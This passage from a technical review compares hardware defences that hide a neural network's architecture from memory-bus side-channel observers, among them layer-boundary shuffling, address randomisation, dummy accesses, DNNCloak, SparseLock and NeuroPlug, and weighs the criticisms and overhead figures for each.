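Shuffling the whole memory at every layer boundary would still multiply the traffic, so Liu and colleagues shuffle only the addresses that the chip uses close to the boundary. A network with L layers needs L − 1 shuffles per run, one at each boundary. The designer limits each shuffle to at most 2ᵇ addresses. In the experiments, b ranged from 6 to 9, which gave limits of 64 to 512 addresses.

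The design places the shuffling window at random, because always shuffling at the same distance from the boundary would reveal where the boundary is. The window lasts 2ᵇ clock cycles and is equally likely to start at any point in the 2ᵇ cycles before the boundary.

Suppose the budget is 64 addresses and the new layer begins at cycle 10,000. One draw might give a window from cycle 9,973 to 10,037, and another a window from 9,941 to 10,005. The boundary could be anywhere inside the window. Liu and colleagues assume that the chip makes at most one memory access per cycle, so the network's accesses in the window cannot exceed the budget. They count only the cycles of the network's own accesses, as if the shuffle took no time.

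At the start of the window, the chip shuffles every address that the network will use during it. Some hold the last inputs and weights that the old layer needs, some will receive that layer's last outputs, and the rest hold the first inputs and weights for the new layer. The chip also includes padding, which is a set of extra addresses chosen at random from anywhere in the network's memory for the dummy accesses to use.

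The shuffle breaks the read-after-write dependency at the point where that dependency reveals most. By the time the new layer first reads a value that the old layer wrote, the chip has moved it, so the read goes to an address that appears unrelated. After the window ends, the new layer reads parts of the map that the chip did not shuffle, and the dependency becomes visible again, but by then it reveals only that the boundary has passed.

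Liu and colleagues assume an observer who can recognise each Melbourne shuffle, because its trace always has the same form, and can see which addresses it covers. The observer can also tell when the window ends, because the network's accesses move outside those addresses. This places the boundary within about 2ᵇ cycles. There is one shuffle for each boundary, so the observer can work out the number of layers by counting shuffles, although the design still protects the layers' dimensions.

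The observer is uncertain because they must consider every position in the window. A layer in the middle of the network has an uncertain start and an uncertain end, which gives about 4,000 combinations with a budget of 64 and about 262,000 with a budget of 512. Many of these combinations will conflict with other evidence in the trace, such as the number of weights the chip has read. Address randomisation and dummy accesses are meant to weaken this evidence.

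### Computing the permutation from a key

A shuffle hides its permutation, but the permutation must also be hard to guess and quick to compute. A stored table would work for a small window, but permuting the whole memory would require a table as large as an ORAM's position map. Liu and colleagues instead use format-preserving encryption to compute each new address from the old one.

*A Synopsis of Format-Preserving Encryption* (Rogaway, 2010) describes encryption whose output has the same form as its input. Such encryption can, for example, turn a 16-digit card number into another 16-digit number. Each key defines a permutation of all the possible inputs, so no two inputs share an output. When the inputs are memory addresses, the encryption assigns each one a new address in the same range. The chip has to store only the key.

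The cipher that Liu and colleagues chose is built on a Feistel network, a structure that dates from around 1971. It repeats a short series of steps, which Dworkin and Mouha (2025), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, set out. The cipher splits the data into two parts, applies a keyed function to one part, uses the result to modify the other, and then swaps the two. Rogaway illustrates this with the number 123456 and three rounds:

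| Round | Left part | Right part | Keyed function of the right part | Left part plus function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | 456 | 516 | 639 |
| 2 | 456 | 639 | 174 | 630 |
| 3 | 639 | 630 | 514 | 153 |

In each round, the old right part becomes the new left part, and the sum becomes the new right part. The last sum is 1,153, but the cipher keeps only the last three digits, so the result is 630153. Anyone with the key can reverse a round, because one part passes through unchanged. They use that part to recompute the keyed function and subtract its output. Three rounds are enough for an illustration, but a real cipher needs more.

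The number of addresses may not fit the cipher exactly. A million addresses need 20-bit numbers, which run up to 1,048,575, so about 4.6 per cent of results would fall outside the address range. Rogaway's solution is to keep encrypting such a result until it falls within the range.

Cryptographers have become more cautious about using these ciphers on small sets. The 2025 draft by Dworkin and Mouha for the US standards agency NIST covers FF1, a cipher from the same family as the one Liu and colleagues used. After researchers found attacks on small sets, the draft required FF1 to have at least a million possible inputs, far more than a shuffle of 512 addresses provides.

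The attacks were on encrypted messages, and may be of little use against a permutation that the chip can change at the next shuffle. Rogaway also describes several alternatives with stronger proofs of security for sets of up to about 1,000 items, where building a full table is practical. In one, the chip encrypts each number in the range with an ordinary cipher and uses the order of the results as the permutation.

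### Address randomisation, before and after

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) began as a defence against software exploits rather than side channels. Many of these exploits use a memory error such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved. An attacker can use the error to overwrite the address at which the program will continue and so redirect it to other code, but they have to know where that code is. ASLR places a program's code, libraries and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker has to guess.

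*The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) compares how Linux, Windows and macOS randomise memory addresses. Linux chooses new locations each time a program starts, while Windows and macOS randomise some parts only when the machine boots. All three tend to move whole sections of memory together, so the distances between items in a section stay the same. An attacker who learns the address of one item can then work out, or at least narrow down, the addresses of others.

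The number of possible locations is limited too. On a 64-bit Intel processor, ordinary programs can use 47 address bits. The lowest 12 give the position within a page of memory, and ASLR cannot change them. That leaves at most 35 bits to randomise, and no system in the comparison randomised all 35.

Liu and colleagues cite *Enhanced Operating System Security Through Efficient and Fine-grained Address Space Randomization* (Giuffrida, Kuijsten and Tanenbaum, 2012) as their source for the technique. It describes a finer-grained version that randomises the operating system itself. Such schemes reorder individual objects in memory, making both their addresses and the distances between them unpredictable. Giuffrida and colleagues also rearrange the system repeatedly while it runs, because an attacker may learn part of any fixed layout. Their programs ran less than 5 per cent slower on average.

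The version for neural networks goes further by permuting every address in the network's memory separately, using the same type of cipher as the shuffle. But it does this only once, when the owner compiles the network, so the layout stays the same for every run. At run time, the chip converts each address the network requests into the permuted one, which adds no memory accesses.

ASLR also protects a different secret, because it hides the addresses themselves from an attacker who exploits a memory error. An observer on the memory bus sees every address, so the defence has to hide what each one contains. In the layout that Liu and colleagues assume, the feature maps follow one another in memory and the weights have a separate area, so an observer can tell a weight from an input by its location. The permutation scatters both over the same range.

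Liu and colleagues conclude that the observer can no longer count the inputs, outputs and weights separately. This holds only if the observer has no clue other than location. Permuting addresses does not remove the other clue Che and Wang describe, that the chip writes feature maps but only reads weights.

For the same reason, address randomisation cannot hide read-after-write dependencies by itself. If the permutation sends address 5 to address 7,302, the observer sees one layer write to 7,302 and the next layer read from it. Only the oblivious shuffle hides this dependency, because it moves the value between the write and the read.

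### One read and one write for each address

Even after the shuffle and the permutation, the observer can count the reads and writes in each window. The chip hides these counts by adding dummy accesses, only to the shuffled addresses, so that by the end of the window it has read and written each shuffled address once.

Suppose a shuffle covers 64 addresses. The network reads 40 of them and writes to another 10, and the remaining 14 are padding. The chip adds 24 dummy reads and 54 dummy writes, so the observer sees 64 reads and 64 writes. If the network had read 25 addresses and written to 30, the observer would have seen the same totals. The observer learns only that the window contained at most 64 real reads and at most 64 real writes.

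Padding raises the observer's upper limits on the number of reads and writes. Without it, the shuffle in this example would cover only 50 addresses, and the limits would be 50 reads and 50 writes. Each extra address raises both limits by one. Liu and colleagues do not say what a dummy write contains, but it must leave the stored value unchanged, because a padding address may hold a weight that the network still uses.

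Further dummies would add traffic without hiding anything more. If the chip read one of the 64 addresses a second time, the observer would see the repetition and still count 64 different addresses, so the upper limit on real reads would not change. The rule therefore gives the most protection that dummies can provide for a shuffle of that size, and the designer has to shuffle more addresses to hide more.

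### What the observer still knows

Liu and colleagues use the shuffle in every version of their defence and work out what an observer learns when they add one or both of the other techniques. The observer has two kinds of evidence: the total number of addresses that the chip reads and writes between any two possible boundaries, and how many of those addresses hold inputs, outputs and weights (the layout).

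With the ordinary layout, the observer can work out what is inside a window. If the writes reach address 5,000 before the window and continue from 5,031 after it, 30 of the shuffled addresses were for outputs.

| Techniques in use | Is the layout visible? | What does the observer know about the numbers of reads and writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | Yes, including the mix of data in each window | Exact numbers for each possible pair of boundaries |
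| Shuffle and address randomisation | No | Exact numbers for each possible pair of boundaries |
| Shuffle and dummy accesses | Yes, including the mix of data in each window | Upper limits only |
| All three | No | Upper limits only |

Without dummy accesses, the observer can rule out any structure that does not match the exact numbers of addresses read and written. For any pair of boundaries the observer considers, the number of addresses read must equal the size of the layer's input map plus its weights, and the number written must equal the size of its output map. With dummy accesses, a structure only has to stay within limits, so many more remain possible.

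An attacker who can see the memory layout can also count how many inputs and how many weights the chip read outside the windows, and rule out any candidate layer too small to account for both. Address randomisation prevents this check, at least under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, and leaves only the totals, which are still exact unless dummy accesses are added. In the experiments, using all three techniques together left many orders of magnitude more candidate structures than any other combination.

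The defence affects only a small part of each layer's traffic. If a layer makes 100,000 accesses, two windows of 512 cycles cover at most about 1 per cent of them. This keeps the overhead low, because it depends mainly on the size of the windows relative to the layers. There are no dummies outside the windows, so the observer can still estimate each layer's size well. The protection comes from the many combinations of map size, filter width and depth that give totals close to the observed ones. Shrivastava and Sarangi doubt that this kind of protection lasts, arguing that earlier defences only add noise, which an attacker can filter out.

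## How well does the three-part defence hold up?

In simulations, shuffling, address randomisation and dummy accesses together left an observer with far more candidate structures than anyone could train. Memory traffic rose by an average of 4 to 39 per cent, depending on the settings. But Liu and colleagues tested the defence only on small networks, and later researchers have criticised the shuffling and the dummy accesses. Some of their criticisms describe a simpler design than the published one. Two others are harder to answer. An observer can use repeated runs to remove random noise, and a large number of candidates is weak evidence of security.

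### Results on four small networks

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on the four simulated networks they had used to repeat the 2018 attack. They assumed that the observer knows which techniques the chip uses and accounts for them. They tried budgets from b = 6 to b = 9 (64 to 512 addresses per shuffle) for each network.

They measured the observer's work in two ways. To find the candidates, the observer solves sets of equations that relate the observed sizes to possible layer dimensions. Without a defence, this took only four to nine sets per network. The observer then has to train every surviving candidate to see which performs best, so Liu and colleagues also counted the candidates:

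| Input image | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Candidates without a defence | Top of the chart's scale with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, one channel | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10⁸ |
| 32 × 32, one channel | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10¹⁴ |
| 32 × 32, three channels | 4 | 3 | 1 | 10¹⁹ |
| 64 × 64, three channels | 5 | 3 | 8 | 10²⁰ |

The results with the defence appear only as log-scale charts, so the right-hand column is a rough guide to the largest counts. At every budget, the three techniques together left many orders of magnitude more candidates than shuffling alone or shuffling with one of the others. The count grew exponentially with b for each network, and also tended to grow exponentially with the number of layers.

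A rough calculation suggests that these large numbers come from the many possible positions of the layer boundaries. With b = 9, each boundary could be in about 512 places. A four-layer network has three boundaries, which gives 512³ or about 134 million combinations. An eight-layer network has seven, which gives about 9 × 10¹⁸. Both figures are within about a factor of ten of the top of the corresponding chart. The match is loose because some combinations allow no workable structure and others allow many.

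The protection grows exponentially with b but only as a power of the extra traffic, because b is itself an exponent. Raising b by one doubles the number of addresses in each shuffle and roughly doubles the extra traffic. Between b = 6 and b = 9, the shuffles became eight times as large and the average overhead 8.8 times as large. Over the same range, the number of boundary combinations in the eight-layer network rose by a factor of about two million, which is roughly the seventh power of the increase in overhead and an excellent trade-off for the owner.

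Liu and colleagues also do not say whether a structure that fits several sets of boundary positions counts once or several times. Dummy accesses loosen the limits, so many structures would fit more than one set. If the total includes repeats, there are fewer different networks than the charts show.

The overheads are clearer. These figures are for all three techniques and give the increase in memory accesses:

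| Network | b = 6 | b = 7 | b = 8 | b = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 4.36% | 11.35% | 12.07% | 35.21% |
| Five layers | 9.31% | 26.44% | 37.95% | 87.58% |
| Seven layers | 2.49% | 3.99% | 9.41% | 17.16% |
| Eight layers | 1.76% | 3.12% | 6.79% | 17.41% |
| Average | 4.48% | 11.23% | 16.56% | 39.34% |

The five-layer network raises the average considerably. Without it, the average at b = 9 would be about 23 per cent. Dummy accesses add less than two percentage points to the overhead on average at any budget, and almost all the rest comes from the shuffles.

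Liu and colleagues conclude that the overhead does not rise as networks get larger, because it depends on the size of each shuffle relative to the layers. Their two largest networks had the lowest overheads. For a layer with a million accesses, shuffling 512 addresses at about 18 transfers each would add less than 1 per cent.

But the observer can estimate the size of a larger layer more precisely in relative terms. To keep the relative uncertainty as high as in the small networks, the owner would have to enlarge the shuffles in proportion to the layer, which would raise the overhead again.

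### What the experiment left out

The overhead was measured in memory accesses, and nobody ran the defence on a real chip. A real network might also have to wait for each shuffle to finish. Liu's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, repeats the experiment without adding hardware tests or larger networks.

The figures also leave out the overhead of encrypting data and computing permutations. Liu and colleagues argue that this overhead is small because most processors now have circuits for AES, the standard encryption method, and the permutation they use is a simple variation on AES. That is plausible for a laptop or server processor, but an accelerator would need encryption circuits fast enough to keep up with its memory. Che and Wang cite work in which full memory encryption cut performance by more than half, whereas the GuardNN prototype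 slowed by only about 3 per cent. For an owner who already encrypts everything, the only added overhead would be re-encrypting the shuffled data.

More seriously, Liu and colleagues leave timing out of their candidate counts, which use only the sizes of maps and filters, even though they assume that the observer can see when each access happens. As Mohammadi and colleagues explain, the 2018 attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh also used each layer's running time, which rises with the number of multiplications, to rule out structures that would run too quickly or too slowly. The shuffles blur the ends of a layer but leave most of its duration visible, so the original attack's timing check would rule out some of the structures that Liu and colleagues counted.

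In 2022, some of the same researchers wrote in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues) that the dummy accesses and address randomisation increase the number of possible structures exponentially and make the attack infeasible. These results are not enough to establish this, because they come from only four simulated networks of at most eight layers.

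### Visible dependencies and the mapping table

Liu and colleagues' design moves data between the write and the read, so it hides the first read-after-write dependency at each boundary. Che and Wang's objection that shuffling cannot hide such dependencies is true of a fixed permutation, but it does not hold for that first dependency.

The objection still applies to most of the feature map. If a layer writes 50,000 values and the shuffle covers at most 512 addresses, about 99 per cent of the map stays where it was. Later reads of those values show which layer wrote them. That reveals little in a simple chain, where each layer feeds only the next, but it would reveal how the layers connect in a network with branches or skip connections. All four test networks were simple chains, so the experiment could not measure this leak.

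Shrivastava and Sarangi make the related criticism that shuffling preserves the average distance between a write and the later read. The average can hardly change because the window holds so little of each map. They classify leakage by four quantities (volume, count, distance and time) and credit the defence with protecting only volume.

Che and Wang also object that the chip would need a mapping table to keep track of the shuffled data, and that this table would be too large to store on the chip. This objection largely doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' design, which computes its permutation from a key. Che and Wang's own defence, DNNCloak, converts addresses with a cipher of the same family, using 6 bytes of on-chip storage and adding a delay of less than three clock cycles.

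The chip must still keep track of moved items, because several shuffles may move the same one, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how it does this. Even a plain list of every moved address would be short for the networks they tested. Seven shuffles of 512 addresses make 3,584 entries, or about 28 KB at 8 bytes each. A network with 100 layers would need about 400 KB, more than twice the 182 KB main buffer of the accelerator that Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated. Storage could therefore become a problem for deep networks on small chips, though the list would still be far smaller than a table for the whole memory.

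### Dummy writes that no layer reads

An observer can easily spot a dummy write if the network never reads the data back. Shrivastava and Sarangi illustrate this with the first layer of a reduced version of VGG16, an image classifier. The layer makes 1,568 real writes, and the defence adds 784 dummy writes. The next layer reads back only the real data, so the observer can discard the rest. Shrivastava and Sarangi say Liu and colleagues' design has this weakness, and argue that a defence must read its dummy data as well as write it.

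The published design already does so inside each window, where the chip reads and writes every shuffled address. Its dummy writes go to addresses that belong to the network's own weights and feature maps, rather than to an area set aside for dummies. The example's figure of 784 dummy writes is also too high, because the first layer ends at a single boundary and the largest shuffle in the experiment covered 512 addresses.

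But the rule stops applying when the window closes. After that, the new layer still reads real outputs that the old layer wrote during the window, but it does not need the old layer's weights, which also received a dummy write. The criticism might therefore apply in a modified form. Neither publication tests this.

Dummy data can fail for a different reason on chips that skip zeros. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) reports that newer attacks filter out the zero-valued elements that several defences add. Liu and colleagues' dummy accesses use real data, so this criticism applies more directly to defences that pad layers with zeros.

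### Noise that repeated runs remove

In their NeuroPlug paper, Shrivastava and Sarangi apply a more general argument to all the earlier defences they examined. Let X be a quantity the observer wants to know, such as the number of blocks a layer moves, and let N be the noise a defence adds. The observer measures Y = X + N. Because the network's structure does not change, X is the same in every run, and only N varies.

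Suppose a layer moves 1,000 blocks and the chip adds a random number of dummies between 0 and 200 on each run. A single measurement leaves 201 possible values for the true count. After 1,000 runs, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one run contained no dummies, so the lowest measurement is almost certainly the true count. An attacker who knows that the chip adds 100 dummies on average can also estimate it by subtracting 100 from the average measurement, which will be close to 1,100.

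A designer could make the chip always add between 300 and 500 dummy accesses. The lowest measurement would then approach 1,300, and the observer would need to know the minimum of 300 to recover the true figure. Shrivastava and Sarangi reply that designers usually build such a number into the hardware, and a dishonest employee could leak it. One leak would expose every chip of that design.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a long-standing rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. By this standard, a constant in the hardware cannot count as a secret. The owner can instead make the constant part of a key that comes with the model, which limits the damage from a leak and lets the owner change the constant.

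This argument fits the dummy accesses poorly compared with other parts of the three-part defence, because they do not add an independent random amount. With a window of 64 addresses, N is 64 − X, so Y is 64 however many times the run is repeated. The owner does not need to keep that number secret.

The position of the window is more vulnerable. The boundary stays in the same place while the chip chooses a random window around it, and there is no noise outside the windows. If the chip chooses a new window for every run, its position is the kind of noise that Shrivastava and Sarangi describe, and repeated runs would let an attacker narrow down the boundary. If the owner chooses one position and uses it for every run on every device, repeated runs reveal nothing more. Liu and colleagues do not specify which they intend, and their experiment does not test repeated runs.

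Shrivastava and Sarangi say they broke all six of the published defences they examined, including this one. They needed at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take no more than 8 to 10 hours on real chips. A customer who runs a model on their own device could do that many runs unless the model's owner could limit them.

The claim is hard to assess for this defence because Shrivastava and Sarangi do not give separate figures for it or report how many candidate structures remained. They were also proposing a rival design, NeuroPlug, and their detailed leakage measurements compared it with two other defences but not this one.

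The NeuroPlug paper's estimates suggest that additive noise is useful if its settings are secret. For VGG16, an observer would have to search about 10²⁶ possibilities if the defence used only additive noise, and about 10⁷⁰ if it used NeuroPlug, which also compresses the data. The paper's argument is therefore strongest against noise whose settings are public or easy to leak.

### An early test of noisy traffic

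Hu and colleagues tested random noise directly in 2019, in their attack on an Nvidia K40 GPU. They used Nvidia's profiling software in place of a probe on the memory bus, and trained a classifier to identify a network's sequence of layers. They generated 8,500 random networks and set aside a fifth to check the results.

Their measure was the label error rate. It counts the layers that someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct the predicted sequence, and divides this by the number of layers in the real one. Without noise, the rate was about 0.08. They then added random noise to the volumes of data read and written:

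| Noise in the read and write volumes | Label error rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 15% or 20% (the paper gives both) | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.16 |

Noise of 30 per cent doubled the error rate, but the classifier still made only about one mistake for every six layers. The noise affected only the traffic volumes, so the classifier could still use running times and the dependencies between GPU programs. Hu and colleagues concluded that fake traffic offers little protection and suggested that fake read-after-write dependencies were more promising. Che and Wang later judged the overhead of these dependencies too high.

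The test is mainly of historical interest because it used a 2019 classifier on an old GPU. It is also weak evidence about Liu and colleagues' design, which concentrates its protection at the boundaries instead of spreading noise over all the traffic. But it shows that an attack can tolerate a fair amount of inaccurate data when several signals support the same answer.

### What a count of candidates measures

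Researchers often measure the strength of an attack or a defence by the change in the number of candidate structures. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Cache Telepathy, an attack that observes a processor's cache, reduced the number of candidates from 5.4 × 10¹² to 16 for VGG-16, and from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier. The figures after the attack are informative because someone could train 16 networks, but the figures before it depend heavily on which options the analyst allows. For VGG-16, 5.4 trillion candidates is equivalent to about six options for each of its 16 layers. Allowing seven would raise the total to 33 trillion without making the network any harder to recognise.

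A plain count also treats every candidate as equally likely. Shrivastava and Sarangi list 802,816 values as one of the map sizes for VGG16. If the maps are square, 16 combinations of width and number of maps give exactly this size. The true one is 64 maps, each 112 values wide. The other 15 include 802,816 maps of a single value each, and one map 896 values wide. Many image networks start with pictures 224 pixels wide and repeatedly halve the width. An observer who knows this would keep only six of the 16, and could rank those by how often designers use them.

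Shrivastava and Sarangi use habits of this kind to reduce the search, noting that most layer sizes in existing networks are multiples of a square number. Liu and colleagues' equations already require square maps, so this rule would not shrink their counts. Other habits, such as the usual proportions between width and number of maps, would shrink them.

Hu and colleagues' results show how much such knowledge can help. On simple chains of layers, a classifier that judged each layer separately had an error rate of 0.18, while one that had learned which layers usually follow which had a rate of 0.065. On networks with more complicated connections, the rates were 0.5 and 0.104.

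For NeuroPlug, Shrivastava and Sarangi therefore used a different measure. They rank each layer's possible sizes by probability, find the rank of the true size, and multiply these ranks across the layers. The product estimates how many guesses a well-informed observer would need. The estimate depends on how well the analyst can model the observer's knowledge, so a network with an unusual design will look safer than one that resembles VGG16.

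Even the average number of guesses can be misleading. Imagine a million candidates, of which ten share 90 per cent of the probability equally and the rest share the remaining 10 per cent. An observer who starts with the ten most likely will succeed within ten guesses 90 per cent of the time. The average is still about 50,000 guesses, because the other 10 per cent of cases take so many. An owner would learn more from the chance that an observer succeeds within a feasible number of guesses.

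In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi warn that without some formal or information-theoretic analysis, researchers may overestimate how secure popular defences are. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes a defence against attacks that damage a network by flipping individual bits in memory. It follows Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that everything about the mechanism is public except its random choices. But it still relies on the older argument that randomness protects the structure by greatly expanding the search space.

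For an attacker who only wants a network that works well, the number of candidate structures matters less than the proportion that perform nearly as well as the original. If one in ten does, the attacker can expect to find one after about ten training runs, whether there are a hundred candidates or 10²⁰. If only one in a billion does, the search would take about a billion runs, which is a lot of computation even for a small network. Liu and colleagues did not report training any of the candidates left by their defence, so the proportion is unknown.

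## Do later accelerator designs hide more for less?

Three later designs, DNNCloak, SparseLock and NeuroPlug, hide more of the memory trace than Liu and colleagues' defence. The first two also appear to run faster than an unprotected chip, but that is because they shrink the data, which an owner can do without disguising anything. Compared with an unprotected chip that also shrinks its data, the disguise adds about 26 per cent to memory time in DNNCloak, nearly half to running time in SparseLock, and probably more than that in NeuroPlug. The security and speed results all come from the designers' own simulations.

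### False layer boundaries

Che and Wang designed DNNCloak with a countermeasure for each of their four leaked signals. They thought there were too many read-after-write dependencies to hide, so they add false boundaries that look like real ones.

The chip splits each layer into several sublayers. If there are two, the first sublayer reads half of the input map and writes half of the output map. The second reads the other half of the input and also reads what the first wrote, although it does not need those values. An observer sees the chip write data and then read it back, as happens between two real layers. The number of sublayers varies randomly from layer to layer, and the average is called the divide rate.

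Splitting still leaves the size of each map visible, because an observer can add up the sizes of the pieces. DNNCloak therefore keeps a random share of each output map in a small buffer on the chip and passes it directly to the next layer, so the observer sees only the rest. In VGG16 the maps for one layer take up 1 to 6 MB, so a 32 KB buffer would hide very little without splitting. At a divide rate of 32, each sublayer handles 32 to 192 KB, and the buffer can hold a much larger share.

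The chip adds dummy accesses during pooling until the access rate matches that of the convolutional layers. Finally, it scatters all the addresses with a keyed cipher, which breaks up the filters' address ranges and makes the dummies hard to recognise by location.

Che and Wang measured the protection on AlexNet. The accuracies are for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

| Divide rate | Candidate structures | Accuracy after retraining |
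|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 24 | 57.30% |
| 8 | 5.53 × 10⁸ | 43.56% |
| 16 | 8.94 × 10¹⁰ | 11.56% |
| 32 | 1.28 × 10¹³ | 0.91% |

The three large counts match the number of ways to place the layer boundaries among the sublayers. AlexNet has eight layers, so a divide rate of 32 gives 256 sublayers with 255 gaps between them. Seven of those gaps are real layer boundaries, and there are 1.28 × 10¹³ ways to choose seven gaps from 255. The same calculation reproduces the figures for rates of 8 and 16.

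The count therefore assumes that an observer knows the number of layers but has no information about which gaps are real. It also assumes that the chip splits all eight layers, although Che and Wang explain the technique only for convolutional layers. AlexNet has five of those, and splitting only them would give about 26 million combinations. However, the large counts leave out layer dimensions, and each combination could have dozens of possible ones. The 24 in the first row counts only these dimensions, so it can't be directly compared with 1.28 × 10¹³.

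The accuracies are also less reassuring than they look. Guessing would score 1 per cent on this test, so a network that scores 0.91 per cent has learned nothing. Che and Wang attribute this to overfitting, but a plain chain of about 256 layers is hard to train at all. The result suggests that an observer who copied every false layer would fail, but it does not show how well the other candidates would perform, including those with only eight layers.

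### Where DNNCloak's speed comes from

Che and Wang recorded the memory accesses of four image classifiers and replayed them in a memory simulator. They measured memory cycles, the clock cycles that the memory takes to serve all the requests. The baseline is a chip with no encryption, disguise or pruning (removing the weights that matter least):

| Configuration | Memory cycles relative to the baseline |
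|---|---|
| Full encryption, no disguise | 1.59 |
| Encryption of 40% of the weights, no disguise | 1.22 |
| DNNCloak's structure defences, no pruning | 1.26 |
| DNNCloak after pruning 40% of the weights | 0.86 |

DNNCloak's structure defences keep the memory busy for 26 per cent longer. Pruning then saves more time than the defences add. On VGG16 it cut memory cycles by 32 per cent and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. But most of that saving would be available without the defences, so DNNCloak would probably slow down a network that is already pruned.

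The networks also differed around the average of 0.86. VGG16 and VGG19 fell to 0.73 and 0.69, while AlexNet and LeNet rose to 1.02 and 1.08. The two VGG networks use filters with nine weights, which take up 72 bytes in the experiment, just over the 64-byte block that the memory delivers at a time. Pruning makes such a filter fit into one block instead of two. This depends on storing each weight in eight bytes, whereas accelerators often use one or two. With one-byte weights, the filter would take up only nine bytes before pruning, so this saving would disappear.

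DNNCloak protects the weights by shuffling them within each filter and encrypting only the record of their new order. About a tenth of the weight data needs encryption, which is why the complete design can outperform full encryption by such a wide margin.

### Why every write needs fresh encryption

The data that false layers write can reveal that they are false. In DNNCloak, as Shrivastava and Sarangi describe it, each sublayer reads the previous sublayer's output and writes it back unchanged along with its own output. If the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext (the encrypted form), the ciphertext does not change either. Real layers rarely overwrite data with identical values, so unchanged ciphertexts point to false accesses.

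It is unclear how far this applies to the published design. Che and Wang mention that the second sublayer reads the first one's output, but not that it writes that output back. They also choose an encryption method that never repeats itself in this way, but they do not explain how the complete design encrypts feature maps, the data in question.

They chose a method called counter mode. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how accelerators use it. The chip keeps a version number for each block and raises it by one at every write. It encrypts the block's address together with the version number to produce a string of bits called a one-time pad. It then flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the pad.

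Suppose the chip writes the value 0110 twice to the same address. If the pads are 1011 and 0010, the ciphertexts are 1101 and 0100, so an observer cannot tell that the value stayed the same. Path ORAM and the Melbourne shuffle re-encrypt everything they move for the same reason. Any design that relies on dummy writes or false layers needs to re-encrypt its data too, because a fake write must leave a new ciphertext as a real one would.

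Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, showed how much repeated ciphertexts can reveal. They studied networks in trusted execution environments, many of which use encryption that depends only on the value, the address and the key, so writing the same value to the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. Repeats are common in neural networks because some of their functions give the same output for many inputs. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero.

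Yuan and colleagues used the repeats in a single run to generate weights for a substitute network that could do the same job. They produced more than 8,000 sets of weights for 17 networks and report accuracies of 77 to 97 per cent. Most of the tests had two classes, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent in those. In one ten-class test, a shallow substitute scored 68 to 73 per cent, but combining 21 sets of weights by vote raised this to 91–94 per cent.

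The method did not need the original network's structure, and knowing it made little difference in the two-class tests. An owner could therefore hide the structure completely and still lose much of the network's value through repeated ciphertexts. Some newer environments prevent other software from reading the ciphertext, but an attacker with a probe on the memory bus can still read it. Yuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a little random noise to intermediate results before writing them, so that identical values become rare.

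Fresh encryption adds memory traffic because most systems store the version numbers off the chip, along with a short code for each block to detect tampering. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an 8-byte code for every 64-byte block is enough to increase traffic by 12.5 per cent. A neural network's schedule of memory writes is known in advance, so several accelerators generate the version numbers on the chip, with no extra memory accesses.

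The encryption circuits also take up space. A standard circuit handles 16 bytes at a time, so one earlier accelerator used four of them to keep up with 64-byte blocks. SeDA makes four different pads from a single circuit by combining its output with keys the circuit already produces. The pads need to differ because reusing one for all four parts of a block, though simpler, would make equal values look equal after encryption.

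SeDA and the 2026 design reduce the overhead of secure memory by about 12 per cent compared with earlier work. They would be useful components of an accelerator that hides a network's structure, but neither defends against architecture extraction on its own. Both papers' threat models exclude side-channel attacks that infer this structure.

### SparseLock and chips that skip zeros

SparseLock (2023) protects accelerators that skip zeros. The volume of memory traffic on these chips does not directly give the size of a feature map, which defeats the usual attacks. But the volume varies with the input, and the HuffDuff attack uses this variation to infer filter sizes.

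Encrypting the weights does not prevent this, because it leaves the number of non-zero values unchanged. Shrivastava and Sarangi's SparseLock instead makes the volume harder to interpret. It compresses and encrypts each tile of a map or filter, packs the tiles into bins of equal size (60 KB in the tests), and always reads or writes a whole bin.

Suppose four tiles shrink to 25, 20, 10 and 30 KB, and each bin holds 60 KB. The first three tiles take up 55 KB. The fourth does not fit, so the chip fills the remaining 5 KB with encrypted zeros and starts another bin. The observer sees two bins of the same size and cannot tell how many tiles either one holds. A table on the chip, usually between 3.5 and 5 KB, records where each tile is. SparseLock also gives each tile a new version number whenever the chip compresses it.

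Shrivastava and Sarangi report that the HuffDuff attack leaves between 40 and 70 candidate structures for VGG16 and ResNet18. When they tried the attack with SparseLock in place, it failed, and they put the number of candidates at about 5 × 10⁹⁸ for VGG16 and 5 × 10⁹⁶ for ResNet18.

SparseLock bases part of its security argument on the difficulty of working out what a set of bins contains. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But that does not guarantee that a typical case is hard, which is what a network's owner needs. The statistical tests are better evidence. Under the HuffDuff attack, SparseLock's memory trace carried almost as little information about filter sizes as random data.

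On the simulated accelerator, compression alone made the networks run 2.5 times as fast as on the unprotected chip. With the complete SparseLock design, they ran 1.7 times as fast, so the disguise and other protections reduced the compressed networks' speed by about a third. DNNCloak took about 1.7 times as long as SparseLock in the same tests, which made it roughly as fast as the unprotected chip.

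### NeuroPlug's two unknowns

In NeuroPlug (2024), Shrivastava and Sarangi keep the compressed tiles and equal bins of their earlier design, and also disguise timing and repeated reads. They designed NeuroPlug to withstand observers who run a network many times to average out random noise.

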